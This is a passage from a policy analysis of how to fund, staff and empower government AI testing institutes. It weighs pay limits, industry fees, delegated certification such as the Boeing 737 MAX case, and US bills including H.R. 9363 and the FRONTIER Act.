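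Limits on moving to industry might make regulators less lenient but also deter recruits. In the model of Kalmenovitz and colleagues, abolishing the one-year American restriction on contact with the old agency would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarises another version of the paper, puts the rise in leniency at almost 3%, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Recruitment would hardly change in either version. These estimates are of little use for predicting the effects of a ban on taking the job at all, because the American rule limits only contact.

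### Drug-approval fees in the United States

A regulator can also get more money by charging the companies it supervises. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can go on sale, has done this since 1992. In fiscal 2025 it charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, and about $404,000 a year for each approved product. These fees raise well over $1 billion a year and cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human drugs.

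In the first five years, the money paid for about 600 more reviewers and support staff, and it sped up approvals. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees did not exempt the agency from federal pay limits, though. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2016 to let the FDA pay some scientists well above the ordinary scale.

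A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it cannot punish the agency for a refusal by withholding payment. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and industry has influence before each renewal, when the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how it will use the money and how quickly it will review applications.

Some evidence suggests that the resulting deadlines affected safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. But companies withdrew about 3% of new drugs for safety reasons both in the eight years before the fees and in the eight years after. The fees and deadlines arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. A fee without promises about speed might carry less risk.

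### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU charges a newer fee under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The European Commission supervises platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and recovers the cost from them. Each service pays in proportion to its number of users, up to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023). A company with a profit of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million, and one that made a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, would pay nothing.

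Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision* that the total charge rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58 million for 2025. The 2025 charge is about £50 million, close to AISI's core budget. Even so, the Commission recruited more slowly than planned, hiring 51 staff (Kroet, 2025). The platform supervisors work in DG CONNECT, the same department as the AI Office, so more money alone is unlikely to end the AI Office's slow recruitment.

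The fee's design protects the supervisors' independence fairly well. The money goes directly to supervision, and a platform cannot choose whether to pay or bargain over how the Commission uses it. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found Meta and TikTok in breach of the law, although both paid the fee. This is only weak evidence, since a few cases don't show what the Commission decided not to pursue.

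Companies have challenged the EU's Digital Services Act supervisory fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but left them in effect for the time being, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set out how it counted users. In March 2026, MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) listed new cases by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat. A regulator that depends on a fee can therefore have a steady income in principle but not know how much of it the courts will let it keep.

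### Delegated certification in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but relies on manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer selects and pays these employees. The arrangement saves the FAA from having to hire specialists in every part of a modern aircraft.

The best-known failure is the FAA's oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During development, Boeing gave more power to a system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The system contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

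The Boeing employees who were delegated to act for the FAA had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported experiencing undue pressure. But delegation alone does not explain the crashes, because the FAA had used it for decades while American air travel became extremely safe. The greater weakness was that the agency had too few people who knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees could act for it and banned managers from interfering with them.

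An AI institute that relied on a developer's test results would be in a similar position, with less experience to draw on. The British prime minister has suggested placing independent experts inside AI companies. They would have a weaker conflict of interest if a public body chose and paid them, but the institute would still need enough specialists of its own to check their work.

### How far the results carry over to AI

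The pay gap in AI is far larger than in any of these studies. Financial regulators who left for the private sector went from about $135,000 to a total package of nearly $300,000, or 2.2 times as much, according to Chen and colleagues. OpenAI's British staff cost an average of about £2.35 million each, 18 times the total compensation of a mid-career engineer at AISI. A 40% raise, equal to the gap the SEC was trying to close, would increase that engineer's salary from £110,000 to £154,000, about 7% of OpenAI's average cost per employee.

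A moderate pay rise could still attract researchers from universities and charities, whose salaries are closer to those at the institutes. The Mexican result probably applies better to these researchers than to a developer's senior engineers, for whom another £44,000 would make little difference.

The effects of any pay reform are hard to judge because the institutes are small. If each of 100 specialists had an 8% chance of leaving in a year, chance alone could produce anything from 3 to 13 departures. At the rate Chen and colleagues found, performance pay would lead three or four more people to leave each year, an increase that could easily go unnoticed. Losing one person also matters more in a small team. The SEC has many attorneys who can take over a case, but an institute may have only one or two people who understand a particular test.

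AI also changes faster than banking or aviation, so a model tester's knowledge goes out of date much sooner than a bank examiner's. The institutes may therefore gain more than bank regulators do from staff who move back and forth, and for some posts that gain could justify the higher turnover.

The risk of leniency could be greater in AI, however. Former financial regulators can work for thousands of banks, law firms and consultancies, so annoying one company does little harm to their careers. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a tester who offends two or three of them loses much of the job market. And toughness helps a tester's career only if other employers can see it. AISI's testers can build a reputation by publishing the faults they find, but CAISI's have had less chance to since the center stopped publishing reports.

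## What the proposed remedies would change

The proposals before Congress would narrow CAISI's budget gap much more than its pay gap. One draft would authorise $100 million a year, ten times the center's current allocation. But the highest salary the center could offer would be about $290,000, less than a quarter of what Anthropic spends per employee on average. Private testing organisations could pay more, though the developers they assess would also be their clients.

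The most detailed proposals are American, because CAISI lacks both AISI's money and the AI Office's legal powers. None of the House proposals would protect CAISI's director from dismissal or require the center to publish its evaluations.

### Larger grants for CAISI

The Commerce Department set up CAISI without a specific law and could close it the same way. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the bipartisan *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 18 June 2026 to give CAISI a legal basis. A revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032.

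That would double CAISI's allocation, but it is $8 million less than NIST requested for fiscal 2027 alone. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorised, though opponents of a larger budget can cite a low authorisation.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet tell how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill later. The committee approved the bill unanimously. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists three other amendments that passed, so the current text may differ from the June version.

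The $100 million figure also appears in a broader proposal that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment on 4 June (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would authorise that amount each year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. CAISI could keep unspent money for later years, which would help if it hired slowly, as the SEC did after its large budget increase. The June text of H.R. 9363 has no carryover provision.

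Only part of the $100 million would pay for testing models. The Great American AI Act draft gives the center 27 duties, including work on labelling AI-generated content, a list of occupations that need more training and a study of weak points in the supply of computer hardware. If half the money went to testing, that would still be five times CAISI's entire current allocation.

Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were about 1,200 times CAISI's budget. Raising CAISI's budget to $20 million would reduce that ratio to 600, and raising it to $100 million would reduce it to 120. With $100 million, CAISI would also have more than AISI's core budget of about $80 million, though probably less than AISI's total budget once AISI starts spending its extra £120 million.

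Both the administration and the industry support more money for CAISI, though their endorsements don't establish how much it should get. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the center would benefit from more resources, and OpenAI asked policymakers in August to strengthen it.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Great American AI Act would also override some state laws on AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats and campaign groups objected to this, while Republicans feared that regulation would hold back innovation. H.R. 9363 avoids that dispute and so has a better chance of passing, but it would provide a fifth as much money as the Act.

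In the Senate, the bipartisan *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also give CAISI a legal basis. It defines the center's mission as helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, which is narrower than the testing role in the House proposals.

A larger grant would come from taxpayers, so it would not make CAISI depend on developers. The center would still depend on Congress and the president, who could cut its budget after an unwelcome report. The House draft would expire three years after enactment, and H.R. 9363 after five, unless Congress renewed them.

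### Higher pay for a few experts

H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft would both let the commerce secretary hire scientists, engineers and other professionals for CAISI as "critical technical experts" outside the normal civil-service rules. The secretary could set each expert's salary individually, without assigning a federal grade, up to the vice president's official salary of about $290,000.

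The House Science Committee text limits the number of people who could benefit to 15, while the draft sets no limit. The draft would also remove the 15-person limit on a similar power that NIST as a whole already has. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the limit in H.R. 9363 but withdrew it because the right number was unclear.

The table compares the new ceiling with the ordinary federal one and with pay at Anthropic. It uses the same assumptions about benefits and shares as the earlier comparison of three cities. The third row represents a mid-career engineer who earns half the company average.

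| | Salary | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal ceiling | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| Proposed ceiling for experts | $290,000 | $377,000 |
| Half of Anthropic's average | $215,000 | $640,000 |
| Anthropic's average | $430,000 | $1.28 million |

An expert paid at the new ceiling would earn 45% more than the ordinary maximum. Anthropic's average total compensation would be 3.4 times the federal maximum instead of 4.9 times, and the mid-career engineer's would be 1.7 times instead of 2.5 times. On these assumptions, CAISI could offer that engineer a higher salary than Anthropic does, and the remaining gap in total compensation would be almost entirely shares.

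Paying 15 people at the new ceiling instead of the old one would add only about $1.8 million a year, including benefits, or 9% of a $20 million budget. The limit of 15 therefore saves little money, though it may reduce resentment among other NIST scientists, who would stay on the ordinary scale. Fifteen experts would be more than a third of a team of 40 but only 6% of a team of 240.

Higher public salaries do not create ties to developers, and they may weaken existing ones by making a later industry job less tempting. The danger is that a secretary who can bypass open competition to hire a leading researcher can also do so to hire a political ally. When AISI received its exemptions, the Civil Service Commission required several rounds of interviews and regular reports on the people AISI hired. Neither House text contains a similar check on individual appointments.

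The AI Talent Act, another bill in Congress, addresses hiring speed rather than salaries. It would create specialist recruitment teams in federal agencies, have technical experts assess candidates and let agencies share lists of those who passed. This could help CAISI recruit people who would accept federal pay but give up during a long application, though it would not change what CAISI can offer someone at Anthropic.

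Fixed terms and secondments can reduce the income a specialist gives up without raising government salaries. The House Science Committee text would require the Commerce Department to report every year on gaps in CAISI's staff and recommend ways to fill them, including fellowships and temporary transfers from other agencies or "non-governmental entities". That phrase could cover companies as well as universities. If a developer kept paying an engineer during a year at CAISI, the engineer would lose no pay but would be testing models for the government while employed by a company that sells them. A secondment from a university or a non-profit carries much less risk of a conflict of interest.

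### What the money would buy

The number of people an institute can employ depends on its budget, the share it spends on staff and the cost of each person:

staff = annual budget × share spent on staff / annual cost per person

Suppose an institute spends 60% of its budget on staff, 20% on computing power, and 20% on test development, participant payments and outside contracts. AISI would then have £36 million for staff from its core budget of £60 million. CAISI would have $60 million for staff from a $100 million grant, or $12 million from a $20 million grant.

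As in the earlier budget comparison, a specialist on ordinary public pay costs £200,000 in London or $250,000 in Washington. An expert paid at the proposed ceiling is assumed to cost $400,000. The developers' figures are OpenAI UK's average of £2.35 million for London and Anthropic's $1.28 million for Washington.

| Pay level | AISI, £60 million | CAISI, $20 million | CAISI, $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
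| Ordinary public pay | 180 people | 48 | 240 |
| Proposed ceiling for experts | Not applicable | 30 | 150 |
| Half the developer's average | 31 | 19 | 94 |
| Developer's average | 15 | 9 | 47 |

The headcount calculated for AISI at ordinary pay is close to its actual staff of about 200, so the assumptions are roughly right for London. The 30 people in the second row are hypothetical, because H.R. 9363 would allow only 15 experts. With 15 experts paid at the ceiling and everyone else on ordinary pay, $12 million would pay for 39 people.

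Matching developers' pay for everyone would leave AISI with 15 people to cover cyber-attacks, biology, safeguards and its other subjects. It would probably do less useful work than it does now, even if all 15 were outstanding. A mixed team makes more sense. With $60 million for staff, CAISI could employ 20 people at $640,000 each, half of Anthropic's average cost, and another 189 on ordinary pay. It would have 31 fewer people than if it paid everyone the ordinary rate, but it could compete for 20 specialists with recent experience at a developer. The proposed ceiling would not allow this because it is too low for those 20 specialists.

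The larger grant would also pay for much more computing. Based on AISI's measurements, testing a dozen models on 96 week-long cyber tasks would cost about $4.9 million in inference. A $20 million grant would leave $4 million for computing, which is not enough for one such round. The same share of a $100 million grant would pay for four rounds, and the same share of AISI's £60 million would pay for three. H.R. 9363 would therefore give CAISI enough people for a serious testing programme but might force it to ration its longest tests.

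CAISI could not immediately spend $100 million well. If it started with 40 people and added a net 100 a year, it would take two years to reach 240. By then, the draft would have one year left before it expired.

### Licensed private verifiers

A government can avoid its own pay rules by leaving much of the checking to private organisations. Obernolte and Trahan proposed this in their draft and then turned that part into a separate bill, the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier.

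Obernolte says the bill aims to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, likes its focus on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill. It takes no corporate donations, so it does not speak for the developers, though it is promoting its own proposal.

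Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license verifiers. Each verifier would have to submit a plan of its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A developer would have to hire a verifier if, over the previous three years, it had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The developer would have to give the verifier access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the developer's safety plans and safeguards were adequate, and the developer would have to respond to any recommended changes.

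Verifiers could pay whatever their clients' fees allowed. The bill does not set those fees, but a team of 30 specialists at half of Anthropic's average cost per employee would cost about $19 million a year. A fee of that size would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which was equivalent to $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Verifiers could largely close the pay gap at no cost to taxpayers. They would also have better access than AISI.

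The drawback is that verifiers would depend on the developers that pay them. Only a few developers would meet the bill's thresholds, so each verifier would have few clients. A verifier with three clients that pay equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left. Developers would also choose their own verifiers and could look for lenient ones. A tester at a public institute who offends a company may lose the chance of a job there, but the institute does not lose its budget.

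The FRONTIER Act contains several safeguards against this:

- The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
- A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.
- The under secretary can order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings.
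- Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the verifiers were and whether there were enough of them.

These rules would give a verifier good reasons to report faults, but the bill is less strict about how verifiers are paid. It requires a separate annual audit of whether a company has followed its own safety plan, and forbids the company to make the auditor's pay depend on the result. For verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations, which could require long contracts or regular changes of verifier. A stronger measure would be for the government to choose the verifier and collect the fee, so that a company could not punish a critical report by hiring someone else.

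The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue them only over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This protection would make the work less risky and attract more organisations, but it would also remove one reason to be careful.

The Commerce Department would still need its own experts to judge whether a verifier's methods are sound, but the FRONTIER Act neither authorises money for this nor allows higher salaries. Verifiers could also recruit CAISI's best staff by offering higher pay. The FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX showed how much a small public staff can miss when it delegates most of the detailed work.

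METR takes no money from AI companies, so to act as a verifier it would have to change that policy or find other funding for the work. The organisations with the best record of independence may therefore be reluctant to apply.

As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Even after enactment, the government would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

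### Charging the developers

The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI recover its costs by charging fees to verifiers and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The money would go into a separate account that the director could use without waiting for Congress. This would avoid the late appropriations that make it hard for CAISI to plan. A company also could not withdraw its payment after a critical report.

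If five developers shared a cost of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million. Anthropic earned that much in less than three hours in the third quarter of 2026. Fees could therefore raise CAISI's budget to any plausible estimate of what it needs, but its pay ceiling would still apply.

The FDA's fees came with deadlines that may have affected safety, so an AI institute should not promise faster reviews in return for payment. Platforms have challenged the European Commission's supervisory fee in court, and developers could challenge CAISI's fees too. The draft requires the center to set its fees through a formal rulemaking process and forbids it to collect more than its costs. These requirements would make the fees fairer, but they would also delay the first payments and give companies something to dispute.

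When Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, they left most of this money out. Large developers would pay only to cover the cost of registering their names, addresses and owners with the government. The new under secretary would have to license verifiers and review their reports, but the bill has no dedicated funding for that work.

### Sharing tests between countries

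AISI and CAISI already test some models together, as they did with Kimi K3. The House Science Committee text would explicitly permit CAISI to share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries.

Sharing would save the most on building tests and less on inference. If two institutes need the same ten cyber ranges, and each range costs $400,000 to build, splitting the cost would save each institute $2 million. That is a fifth of CAISI's present budget but only about 2.5% of AISI's.

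Too much sharing between institutes would remove a useful check. If AISI and CAISI had assessed GLM-5.2 with the same tasks, a mistake in those tasks could have misled both. The institutes would do better to share software, computing power and staff while each keeps some tasks private.

AISI's larger team could also help the AI Office use its right of access. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, though it is unclear whether a foreign government body could qualify. Sharing would do little to protect AISI from another American request to withhold models, since it would still be seeking access from the same companies.

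### Duties to supply access and computing power

A law could require developers to give public testers access to their models and to supply the computing power needed to run them during tests. Article 92 of the AI Act already provides for access in Europe. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to the largest developers' systems, but it does not specify who pays for the computing.

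Such a duty would nearly remove the compute gap for tests of closed models. The burden would be small, since the week-long cyber tests would cost about $408,000 for one model, or about 0.002% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. An institute would still need its own computers to test open-weight models and do its own research.

Requiring developers to supply testers with computing power would protect the testers' independence better than voluntary credits, because a company could not withdraw it after a bad result. The law would need to guarantee a minimum amount and let testers ask for more when they found something alarming. Otherwise a company could comply while supplying too little for a thorough search. Testers would also need protection against developers studying their questions, such as a ban on using test records in training.

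A legal duty might make developers less cooperative in other ways. AISI's staff now discuss faults informally with the companies' engineers, who might become more guarded if those conversations could lead to a penalty. Reliable access seems worth that risk, as long as companies still have a quick way to report and fix faults.

### Legal powers and political independence

People who put legal powers and political independence ahead of funding can point out that money would not have prevented the most serious setbacks of 2026: AISI lost early access, and CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing reports.

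The House proposals for CAISI do little about them. Under the House Science Committee text, CAISI could evaluate American developers' models through voluntary agreements but would have no power to regulate. No American government body could regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISI. This may encourage companies to share more, but if CAISI discovered a serious danger, it might be unable to pass the company's information to a regulator who could act on it. The Great American AI Act draft has a similar restriction on its voluntary testing.

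The same proposals leave the center under political control. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. Under H.R. 9363 the director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to, so the law would not have prevented CAISI's silence after July. The bill would offer some protection against interference, because publications would go through NIST's usual scientific review and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

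A duty to publish results by a set deadline would cost almost nothing. It would need exceptions for details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, but the center could still publish a summary. Protecting the director from dismissal without good reason would be harder, since American courts have in recent years given presidents more freedom to remove officials.

Of the proposed remedies, the FRONTIER Act would create the strongest legal powers. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of more than $1 billion. A developer that ignored the order could have to pay up to $10 million a day. But the secretary could act, or decline to act, against the advice of the under secretary, who would have more technical staff. Political considerations may therefore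 lead the secretary to use the power too rarely against a favoured company or too readily against an unpopular one.

Using that power would also take technical skill. A first emergency order could last no more than 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A government without experienced testers would struggle to gather that evidence in time, or would have to rely on the verifier that the developer had hired. The AI Office similarly has strong powers but few testers.

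Legal powers therefore matter more than money for AISI, which already has skilled staff but no right to access models. For the AI Office, money probably matters more than legal powers, though it also needs to hire faster. CAISI needs both money and legal powers, as well as a director who can publish unwelcome results without losing their job.
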